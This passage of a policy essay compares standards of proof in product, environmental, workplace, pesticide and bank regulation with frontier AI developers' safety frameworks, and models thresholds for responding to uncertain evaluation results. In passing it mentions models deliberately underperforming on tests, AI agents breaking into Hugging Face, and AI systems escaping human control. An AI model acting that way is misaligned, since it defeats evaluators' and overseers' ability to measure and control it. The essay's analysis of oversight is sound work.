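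The firm is required only to file a report. The regulations cover recalls and other remedies separately, and a firm that disputes a recall is entitled to a hearing before the regulator can order the recall. The firm does not need to appeal against its own report, because it can deny the hazard in the report.

Late reports can be expensive. In *CPSC Reporting Requirement Penalties Continue*, the law firm Paley Rothman writes that a 2008 law dramatically increased the penalties and that the regulator made late reporting an enforcement priority. At that time, companies could join a voluntary scheme that protected them from civil penalties if they used objective criteria to decide when to report, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2008). The criteria made it harder to dispute whether a company should have known that its information was reportable.

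A similar duty would have covered the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company thought it "plausible" that AI had more than doubled its pace of research. Anthropic would probably have had to tell a regulator within days, and could have added that it did not believe it had crossed its threshold. But the reporting duty would not have required Anthropic to change its models or security.

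### Leaded petrol and the meaning of "will endanger"

A regulator needs a stronger justification to change what an industry produces. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered annual reductions in the lead content of petrol. The agency relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies challenged the order in court.

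The dispute was partly about whether "will endanger" required proof that lead from cars was harming people. Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records that three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the regulations as arbitrary and capricious in January 1975. The full court reversed that decision in March 1976. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* held that the EPA could assess the risk of harm and, if it found the risk significant, act to prevent the harm. It wrote that regulation under a precautionary law "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

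The EPA could act on a significant risk without proving that anyone had been hurt. It required a gradual reduction, which the companies could challenge in court and did for about three years.

The ruling is a weaker precedent for AI than it may seem. A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter describes the EPA's authority as "relatively specific" and precautionary, and most laws do not give regulators such authority. The judges also gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the words "will endanger". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts no longer defer in that way to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

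### Benzene and the burden of proof

In the 1970s, over a million American workers were exposed to benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents. By then, studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the average concentration allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

OSHA had little evidence about the effects of benzene at 10 parts per million. Its research arm had declined to recommend a lower limit in 1974 because all known leukaemia cases involved very high exposures. In 1976, it called the link to leukaemia "conclusive" but still had no data on how the danger varied with the dose. A study of two Ohio factories then found at least five times the expected number of leukaemia cases, but the report OSHA received wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 parts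 per million.

OSHA's policy for any carcinogen was to presume that no level of exposure was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It did not think it needed better data to do this. This was a rule-out standard, like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority concluded that OSHA first had to find that workplaces posed a significant risk that a stricter limit could reduce. They held that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that some level was safe. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk.

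That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it applies to the existence of a risk, not to the harm itself. Suppose evaluators are 70% confident that a model gives terrorists a 2% chance per year of carrying out a major attack. The attack is unlikely, but if a 2% chance counts as significant, it is more likely than not that a significant risk exists. The justices also wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty and did not have to wait for deaths.

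Although the two rulings had different results, both allowed a regulator to act on uncertain evidence once it had found a significant risk. The EPA had made such a finding about lead, while OSHA had relied on a general presumption instead of assessing the risk of benzene at the level it wanted to forbid. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and would have upheld OSHA's limit. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he argued that courts should defer more to regulators when the science is very uncertain, and that the law did not require a finding of significant risk.

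An AI developer can adopt a rule-out standard for itself without anyone's permission. A US agency could impose one only if Congress clearly put the burden of proof on developers. Otherwise, a company could cite the Benzene case to argue that the agency had to find a significant risk first.

### When "probably" became "known"

The glyphosate litigation shows what can happen when one body makes an uncertain finding and another imposes a duty based on it. Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, made by Monsanto. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" to humans. IARC had found "sufficient evidence" of cancer in laboratory animals but only "limited evidence" in people. Its categories describe how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how likely the substance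 is to do so at the doses people normally receive.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state added glyphosate to its list in 2017 because of IARC's classification. Businesses using the standard warning would have told customers that glyphosate "is known to the State of California to cause cancer". A business that failed to give an adequate warning could face penalties of up to $2,500 a day (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020). Public prosecutors could sue, and so could private citizens, who could recover their lawyers' fees.

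The warning label said glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer, while IARC had said only that it "probably" did. The EPA considered glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", according to Courthouse News. Monsanto and several farming groups sued, arguing that California was forcing them to make a misleading statement about their products. A federal court blocked the warning temporarily in 2018 and permanently in 2020.

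The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the block on California's glyphosate warning by two votes to one in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The state can more easily require a business to give a factual, uncontroversial warning, but this one was controversial. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the majority's objection to warnings of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body". The majority also thought California had less burdensome ways to convey its message than making companies do it, according to Kelley Drye's *Prop 65 Glyphosate Warnings Violate First Amendment Proscription Against Government-Compelled Speech*.

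A law that required AI developers to announce that a model "is dangerous" whenever an evaluator found it "plausible" could fail for the same reason. Developers would have weaker grounds to object if the law instead required them to publish the finding in the evaluator's own words, along with any contrary findings. A duty to restrict access to the model or secure its weights would not raise this objection, because it would not force the developer to say anything.

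The disagreement between IARC and the EPA also affected people who said Roundup had made them ill. John Durnell had used the weedkiller for two decades when doctors diagnosed him with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him, and a state appeals court upheld the award.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Joshua Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that federal pesticide law bars state failure-to-warn claims over cancer if the EPA has registered a pesticide and approved its label without a cancer warning. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the dissenting justices warned that manufacturers might have less incentive to seek label changes when new evidence of risk emerged. Monsanto could still pay a great deal, because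 a judge had given preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

IARC's finding was therefore enough for California to require a warning, but it could not override a federal regulator that had reviewed the evidence and disagreed. The same conflict could arise over AI if Congress created an agency to approve models and barred states from adding requirements. An approval based on weak tests might then protect a developer from state law, even if outside evaluators thought the model dangerous. Amodei's proposal would reduce that risk by letting states adopt stricter rules.

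### How sure bank examiners must be

US bank examiners can require a bank to correct a problem before the bank has lost any money. They do this by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a finding serious enough to go to the bank's board. In October 2025, two regulators proposed to narrow the grounds for such findings, and banks and their critics have since argued over how much evidence examiners should need.

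The regulators are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. They published the final rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, with an effective date of 2 November. The rule creates three kinds of finding and requires stronger evidence for stronger responses.

| Finding | Evidence needed | Consequence |
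|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet the standard below | The bank may ignore it, though the underlying facts can affect its rating |
| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent conduct that "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions | The bank must correct the problem |
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent conduct that is "likely" to cause material financial harm if it continues | The regulator can order the bank to stop and, in serious cases, fine it or end its deposit insurance |

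Conduct that has already caused material harm can support either of the two stronger findings, and examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention when a bank has broken a banking law.

Some commenters wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51%. Others objected that nobody can calculate such a figure credibly. The regulators decided that harm must be more than "merely possible" but declined to set a percentage because it would give "a false sense of precision". They also declined to assign a formal burden of proof. Examiners must justify their findings with "objective facts and sound reasoning" and explain the basis for them to the bank. A bank that disagrees can appeal to the regulator.

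The new definition of an unsafe practice is narrower than an influential one that John Horne, a bank regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He considered imprudent conduct unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Critics of the new rule warned that regulators would often act too late if they waited until harm was likely, and would miss disasters that were improbable but very damaging. The regulators replied that examiners could still issue a matter requiring attention on weaker evidence. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that supports the rule, says examiners' informal findings often operate as "de facto mandates". The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million because examiners will issue fewer matters requiring attention. It concedes that examiners might discover some risks later, but considers this unlikely.

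Both sides could cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The regulators argue that examiners could have acted under the new standard throughout 2022, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable and the bank was vulnerable to it. A foreseeable outcome, they write, need not be the most likely one. This is a sensible standard for uncertain dangers, but calling the rise foreseeable is much easier now than it would have been for an examiner who had to convince a sceptical bank at the time.

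Under a comparable standard for AI, an examiner might have required Anthropic to tighten its security once it was "plausible" that the company had crossed its threshold, without having to show that this was likely. But the new bank rule would be a poor model for findings about a company's procedures. At a bank, a weakness like the one METR found in Anthropic's February risk report would usually lead only to a supervisory observation, which the bank could ignore. Some commenters argued that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the regulators said this did not match their experience. Bank examiners can also check balance sheets, whereas AI evaluators who cannot measure a danger directly may have to rely mostly on the quality of a developer's tests and reasoning.

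### Where the comparison with AI fails

All these regulators could learn from past harm. Product firms receive complaints and injury reports, OSHA had leukaemia cases at high exposures, and bank examiners can study failed banks. No comparable record exists of AI-assisted biological attacks or of AI systems escaping human control, and nobody should want to wait for one. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because investigators could examine what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This makes cybersecurity the most promising area for a duty modelled on product reporting.

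Other fields also have more settled tests. Banks measure capital and liquidity in standard ways, and toxicologists have long experience of animal studies. AI developers choose many of their own tests, and new models can make those tests obsolete within months. Still, the older fields also involve disagreement and judgment. IARC and the EPA reached different conclusions about the same weedkiller, and the bank regulators refused to publish a list of what counts as prudent banking. They could leave that judgment to examiners partly because banks have been supervised for generations. Evaluators who judge whether an AI developer has been prudent have far less past practice to compare its conduct with.

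The difference in legal powers matters most. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the evaluators' findings are closer to supervisory observations, because the company can decline to act on them. In the United States, no regulator has a general power to make an AI developer strengthen its safeguards on the grounds that a model may be dangerous. The European Commission can at least request stronger safeguards.

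Giving an agency that power would also mean giving developers a way to appeal, and appeals have been slow compared with AI development. The case over leaded petrol took about three years, and the case over California's glyphosate warning took about six. Courts also suspended some duties long before reaching a final decision. One court blocked OSHA's emergency limit on benzene two days before it was due to take effect, and another blocked the glyphosate warning five years before the Ninth Circuit ruled. If a developer could delay its safeguards until an appeal ended, it would probably have replaced the model before anyone decided whether the safeguards were necessary.

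## How much evidence should be enough to require a response

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out the question of how much evidence should be enough to require action, which regulators and courts in other fields have argued about openly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

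The frameworks did worst on risk analysis, with a median score of 17%. This category covers how a company decides what risk it will accept and turns that decision into thresholds. A company that copied the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would still have scored only 28% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, whereas good methods of risk analysis for AI may not exist yet.

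No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI quantified severe harm but did not state an acceptable probability of it. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI substantially accelerating research, but version 3.0 removed that figure and referred only to "historical rates".

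These scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their actions, and they depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the company G42's framework, which came third. They scored Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 replaced it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) suggests little has changed. Its expert panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. The Future of Life Institute found thresholds were still "rarely quantitative", so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the panel used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence.

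A framework with a numerical threshold also needs a number for how likely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before the developer has to respond. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, is reached if a model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. But OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that this has happened, and Anthropic did not do so for its factor of 2.

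### Words and percentages

Evaluators usually express probability in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US intelligence agencies do too, but both have assigned percentages to the words they use.

| Expression | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
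| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

On the intelligence scale, "probable" means the same as "likely", so an analyst could write that an event with a 60% chance will probably happen. The climate panel does not define "probably". Its nearest term, "likely", starts at 66%, so its authors would have to describe a 60% chance as "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not".

The word "unlikely" matters more for AI, because Anthropic's old rule required the company to show that a model was unlikely to have reached a threshold. The rough estimate of the chance that Anthropic had doubled its pace of research was 40%, which counts as "unlikely" on the intelligence scale but is too high to count on the climate scale. Two developers using different scales could therefore apply the same rule in good faith to the same estimate, and only one would have to act.

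Neither scale includes "plausible" or "cannot rule out." An evaluator could truthfully write that she cannot rule out a danger whether she thought its probability was 2% or 90%. METR and OpenAI could keep using these phrases if they added a probability range.

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts report how likely a conclusion is separately from their confidence in it, meaning how good the evidence is. Anthropic did not distinguish the two when it called its negative finding on Mythos 5.2 "uncertain". It may have meant that there was a 45% chance the model had crossed the threshold, or that the chance was about 5% but the evidence was weak.

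### When a response is worth its cost

A percentage does not settle what a developer should do, because that also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, and H the harm to expect if it is dangerous and the developer does nothing. H is an average, so a 2% chance of a catastrophe costing 10,000 gives an H of 200. If a response costs c and prevents a share e of the harm, it prevents p × e × H on average. It is worth taking when

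p × e × H > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (e × H).

Suppose H is 200 and the developer can limit access to the model, apply strong safeguards or halt development. The figures below are invented and could be in billions of dollars. The last two columns add the cost of each response to the average harm that would remain.

| Response | Cost (c) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Best choice from | Total cost if p is 3% | Total cost if p is 30% |
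|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 60 |
| Limit access | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7% | 5.2 | 43 |
| Strong safeguards | 10 | 0.8 | 9% | 11.2 | 22 |
| Halt | 25 | 0.98 | 42% | 25.1 | 26.2 |

Limiting access is worth its cost once p exceeds 1 ÷ (0.3 × 200), or about 1.7%. By the same formula, safeguards are better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 6%, and halting is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 13%. But the developer has other options besides doing nothing, so it should compare each response with the next cheaper one.

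Safeguards cost 9 more than limiting access and prevent another 0.5 of the harm, so they become the better choice when the probability of danger reaches 9 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 9%. Halting costs 15 more than safeguards and prevents only another 0.18 of the harm, so it becomes the better choice at 15 ÷ (0.18 × 200), or about 42%. A developer that compared halting only with doing nothing would halt at 13%, although safeguards would prevent most of the harm for less than half the cost.

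No single standard of proof works for all three responses. If the developer did nothing until danger was more likely than not, it would face an expected loss of 60 when the probability of danger was 30%, although safeguards would have reduced the total to 22. If it halted whenever it could not rule out danger, it would lose about 25 when the probability was 3%, although limiting access would have reduced the total to about 5. The developer does better with a low standard for less burdensome responses and a higher one for more burdensome ones, much as US bank regulators require stronger evidence for stronger orders.

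Preparing safeguards in advance changes these standards. If the developer has already built most of its safeguards, so that the burden of applying them is 4 instead of 10, they become worthwhile at 3% instead of 9%, and halting becomes the better choice only at 58%. This supports Anthropic's decision to prepare its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. Because the remaining burden was modest, weak evidence was enough to justify using them.

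### What a test result changes

Bayes' theorem shows how much an evaluation should change the developer's estimate of p. Suppose the developer's estimate before testing, called the prior, is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. The test gives a positive result for 80% of dangerous models, but also for 20% of harmless ones.

Out of 100 such models, 10 would be dangerous, and 8 of those would test positive. Of the 90 harmless models, 18 would also test positive. Only 8 of the 26 positive results would come from dangerous models, so a positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 31%. Of the 74 models that test negative, 2 would be dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 3%.

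Given the costs above, the developer should apply strong safeguards after a positive result and limit access after a negative one. Neither result establishes whether the model is dangerous. An evaluator might reasonably report both as "we cannot rule it out", although the percentages show that they justify very different responses.

The prior of 10% was already above the 9% at which safeguards become worthwhile. The developer should therefore have safeguards in place while it waits for the test, and could relax them if the result is negative. This resembles a rule-out standard, but here it is based on the estimated risk and the cost of the response.

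The example also shows how much the developer should be willing to pay for the test. Without the test, the best choice is safeguards, at a total expected cost of 14. The test lets the developer use the cheaper response in the 74% of cases where the result is negative, which lowers the average total to about 9.3. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 4.7, nearly half as much as the safeguards themselves. A company that skips an expensive laboratory trial to save money may raise its total expected cost.

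### Disputed numbers

Applying this rule to a real model requires an estimate of H, and people disagree widely about it. All the switching points move in inverse proportion to H. If H is 2,000 instead of 200, safeguards become worthwhile at 0.9% and a halt at about 4%, so the developer would need strong safeguards even after a negative test. If H is 20,000, the developer should halt even after a negative test. If H is 50, a positive result justifies only limited access, and no probability justifies a halt.

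If someone thinks a model could cause human extinction, H may be so large that almost any doubt justifies a halt. The rule cannot settle whether that is right, but it helps show where people disagree. Two people who agree about the tests may still want different responses because they expect different amounts of harm.

A developer also has a reason to choose a low figure for H, because other people would suffer most of the harm. If the company counted only a tenth of that harm, H would fall from 200 to 20. Limiting access would then seem worthwhile only at a probability of 17% or more, safeguards only at 90% or more, and halting never. This is a strong argument for letting a public body set H, or at least a minimum value.

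The prior is almost as hard to agree on. Here is the same test with three different priors, keeping H at 200.

| Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8%: limit access | 0.5%: do nothing |
| 10% | 31%: strong safeguards | 3%: limit access |
| 30% | 63%: halt | 10%: strong safeguards |

Someone whose prior is 30% should respond to a negative result as strongly as someone whose prior is 10% responds to a positive one. A developer could therefore pick a prior after the test to suit the response it wanted. Developers could reduce this problem by recording their prior before running the test, preferably along with estimates from people outside the company.

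Repeated tests are also hard to interpret because tests of the same model often share faults. Two sets of written questions may both miss practical laboratory skill, and the same poor prompting may make a capable model fail both. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, two positive results would raise a prior of 10% to 64%, enough to require a halt, while two negative results would lower it to 0.7%, low enough to require no action. If further tests only repeat the first one's errors, the probability stays at 31% after positive results or 3% after negative ones, however many tests the developer runs.

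Competitors affect e, the share of the harm that a response prevents. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors' models already posed. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Halting does achieve less if another developer is about to release an equally dangerous model. If a competitor's release halved the effect of every response in the example, all the switching points would double, and halting would be worthwhile only at 83% or above. But a developer that relies on this argument should have to show that the competitor's model exists and is comparable. Otherwise, every developer could cite the others as a reason to do less.

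The developer does not need an exact probability to use these percentages, though some people will object that they are falsely precise, as bank regulators did when they refused to define "likely" numerically. If its evaluators think the probability is between 10% and 40%, the whole range justifies strong safeguards. If the range crosses a switching point, the developer can use the average, because the expected harm rises in proportion to p. An estimate that is equally likely to be 5% or 15% justifies the same response as a firm 10%. Poor evidence is a reason to run more tests, and the developer can still choose the best response for now.

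### What developers would have to report

Outsiders could check such a decision only if developers published much more about their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but does not fully cover trials with human participants.

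Under STREAM, a developer should state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has them, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

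Bayes' theorem can express that difference. Suppose 95% of dangerous models would score above the line, but so would 60% of harmless ones. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, a high score raises it only to 15%, while a low score reduces it to 1.4%. In the cost example, the developer would keep strong safeguards after a high score and would not need to act after a low one. An easy test can therefore be much better at clearing a model than at showing that it is dangerous, as Righetti argued.

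McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. In their example, a developer tells the UK and US government AI institutes beforehand that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if the model meets at least three of five conditions. These include improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points and outperforming the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Such a commitment would make it harder for the developer to explain away a result it disliked.

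Other criteria cover uncertainties that a single score doesn't show. Developers should report the margin of error, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how people performed on the same test. They should also estimate how much better the model might perform within three to six months, and state how long their staff had to consider the results before release. A developer can omit from the public report any details that would help an attacker, provided it gives them to an independent body and that body confirms this.

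STREAM would still not supply everything the cost rule needs. It does not require developers to state the probability that a model is dangerous, or how often a test misses dangerous models and flags harmless ones. A margin of error does not provide this information. If a model scores 47%, plus or minus 5 points, readers know the score fairly precisely but may not know whether a model with that score could help someone make a weapon.

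Error rates are hard to measure because evaluators have no collection of models known to be dangerous. They could estimate some of these rates by giving a written test to people whose laboratory skills they have already checked. If many people who failed in the laboratory did well on the test, it would probably produce many false alarms for models too. This method would not show how often a model deliberately underperforms.

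Developers' reports fell far short of the standard shortly before it was published. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three reports completely failed the same seven criteria. In particular, none gave concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Anthropic had published upper and lower thresholds for some individual tests of Claude Opus 4, but readers could not tell which combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

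The way a developer runs a test can also hide a change in the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology experiments, in which they had to pick one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone using OpenAI's figures to update an estimate of danger would have missed this improvement.

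Google's report had the opposite problem, because it gave the margin of error on this virology test but no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six chemical and biological tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three and might have matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, Google could have given readers a much better idea of the model's ability by including the existing expert scores.

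STREAM also asks developers to describe notable disagreements among their staff. In its example, three of eight safety team members dispute the majority's conclusion about the level of risk. The developer could go further and publish each evaluator's probability. If the estimates ranged from 5% to 45% and averaged 20%, the average would justify strong safeguards in the cost example, but readers would know that at least one evaluator's estimate was high enough to justify a halt.

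## Whether the response should be automatic

A developer can work out which response is worthwhile and still not carry it out, because the people who decide also want to release the model. An automatic response removes their discretion. Once an evaluator reports a finding named in the rule, the developer must respond without reconsidering the case. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works roughly like this. A finding about a whole model is a harder case, because the response may take months and delay a product.

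### Promises made in advance

When a company writes its safety framework, it doesn't yet know which product a rule would delay or which competitor would benefit. By the time a worrying result arrives, the company has a launch date and customers waiting. Employees who want a delay can cite the earlier promise, and anyone who wants to go ahead has to argue for breaking it.

Painter, whose team at METR advises companies on these policies, has seen such promises lead companies to hire more security and safety staff. He says managers take that work more seriously when a missing safeguard could become "the rate-limiting step" for the next model. Anthropic reports that it developed its classifiers to comply with its own policy. Both helped create the kind of policy they are judging, but they describe the same mechanism, and Anthropic did build the classifiers.

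This is good evidence that a promise makes a company prepare, but poor evidence that an unprepared company will stop. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before it had to keep it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they had already thought a pause unlikely. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic had already removed from its policy an original promise to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. A company that has set no money aside will find a pause hard to start, even if its policy requires one.

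Williams and Freund still think the pledge made it riskier for Anthropic to release a badly protected model, because the public and perhaps regulators would have noticed. Anthropic also lost some trust by withdrawing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks to what extent the company broke its promises. But the damage to a company's reputation doesn't grow with the value of the model, so it is least likely to deter the most valuable releases.

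Painter adds that even people who doubt that AI is dangerous should accept conditional rules, because if they are right, no model will reach the threshold and the rule will impose no burden. That is true of a rule that waits for a demonstrated capability, but a rule-out standard can be a burden even if the sceptics are right. It requires protections for models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, as Anthropic's did with Opus 4. Sceptics are therefore less likely to support triggers that require less proof.

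### What outsiders could check

If a developer has promised a specific response to a specific finding, outsiders can check whether it kept that promise. They can't do this if its framework says only that senior staff will consider the evidence.

It is harder for the public to tell whether the trigger has been met. After METR's autumn assessment, the public had the main conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. People could therefore check a trigger based on the evaluator's published conclusion, but not one based on the evidence itself. If Anthropic had promised to respond whenever METR called a crossing "plausible", anyone who read the first lines of METR's review would have known that a response was due.

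They would still have had to trust METR's judgement. Painter wants more outside researchers to examine how companies interpret their tests. He warns that otherwise a company could publish long evaluations that nobody with the right expertise reads.

### The burden on developers

A binding trigger can also settle who must supply the evidence. There are good reasons to choose the developer, which has the model, the training records, and far more money and staff than any outside evaluator. If evaluators have to prove danger, the developer benefits from everything they miss. A mistaken release could also do far more harm than a mistaken delay. American drug companies already work under a similar rule, since they must do the research and wait for approval before selling a new drug.

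Collman and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but do not write on its behalf, show how easily a framework can hide the problem. They examined five developers' frameworks from late 2023 to March 2025 and added words they thought the companies had left out. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose".

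Collman and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for only one of the two ways an assessment can err. If a test wrongly flagged a model, OpenAI could investigate further and overrule the result, but it had no way to notice when a test had wrongly cleared one. Collman and colleagues conclude that a company in this position should make very conservative decisions. They want developers to publish the total risk they think they are running, the risk they would accept, and how they would balance missed dangers against false alarms. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

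A developer may be unable to meet the burden. A drug company can give its product to patients and measure their health, but nobody can run a comparable trial of a catastrophe. If a better test exists, such as a laboratory trial in biology, and the developer has not paid for it, it is fair to make the developer run the test or accept the safeguards. But the same rule amounts to a ban if no available test could settle the question.

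Collman and colleagues would accept an indefinite ban because they believe that artificial superintelligence, if anyone built it with today's understanding, would most likely lead to disaster. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower would not accept such a ban, and no rule about the burden of proof can settle that disagreement.

### The case for judgement

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the writing of Anthropic's version 3.0, doubts that anyone can write rigorous rules yet. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core. AI could do many kinds of harm, and researchers cannot study the most dangerous systems before they exist. He thinks mature risk management could take decades. Delaying AI development until then seems unrealistic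 to him, but he finds leaving it unrestricted no more appealing.

He suggests that companies develop safety rules as they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He argues that critics should worry less about a framework's rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions the framework left open.

Anthropic does well on the first of those measures, since its policy reached version 3.4 less than five months after version 3.0. But the number of revisions is a poor measure of progress, because a revision can weaken a rule as easily as improve it. Revision is also compatible with binding triggers. A developer could revise its rules as often as it liked, provided each new version applied only to models it had not yet tested. It could then learn from its mistakes but could not change a threshold after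 seeing a model's score.

The disruption caused by a false alarm is a better reason for discretion, though it varies with the response and the company. Painter said in 2025 that some companies had reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might take the whole team and halt its research. Anthropic needed only about 5% of its staff for security and related work under ASL-3. An automatic response that is tolerable for a large developer could therefore halt a small one's research. This favours automatic responses that any developer can carry out while continuing its research, such as limiting who may use a model.

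Competitors are the other main reason for discretion. METR's original proposal for these policies let a developer continue if it thought that others already posed an intolerable risk and that stopping would make matters worse. But the developer would have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was immediate.

Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception to its pledge only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund explain that the second version extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They argue that by 2026 Anthropic could keep its pledge and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own models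 added little risk. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

The argument about competitors is persuasive for long pauses but much weaker for small responses, because a competitor gains little when another company uses classifiers or limits a new model to safety staff for a few weeks.

### How a binding rule changes behaviour

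If one finding triggers a very costly response, people have a reason to avoid that finding. Requiring smaller responses to weaker findings reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, halting development cost 25 and strong safeguards cost 10. If a rule required a halt when a model was "probably" dangerous and nothing otherwise, the developer would save 25 by avoiding that word. If the rule also required strong safeguards for weaker findings, the developer would still save 15.

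The best evidence of this incentive comes from Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, the company justified version 3.0 of its policy partly by saying that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, although it also supported a change the company wanted. It does not establish that anyone changed a finding because of the incentive.

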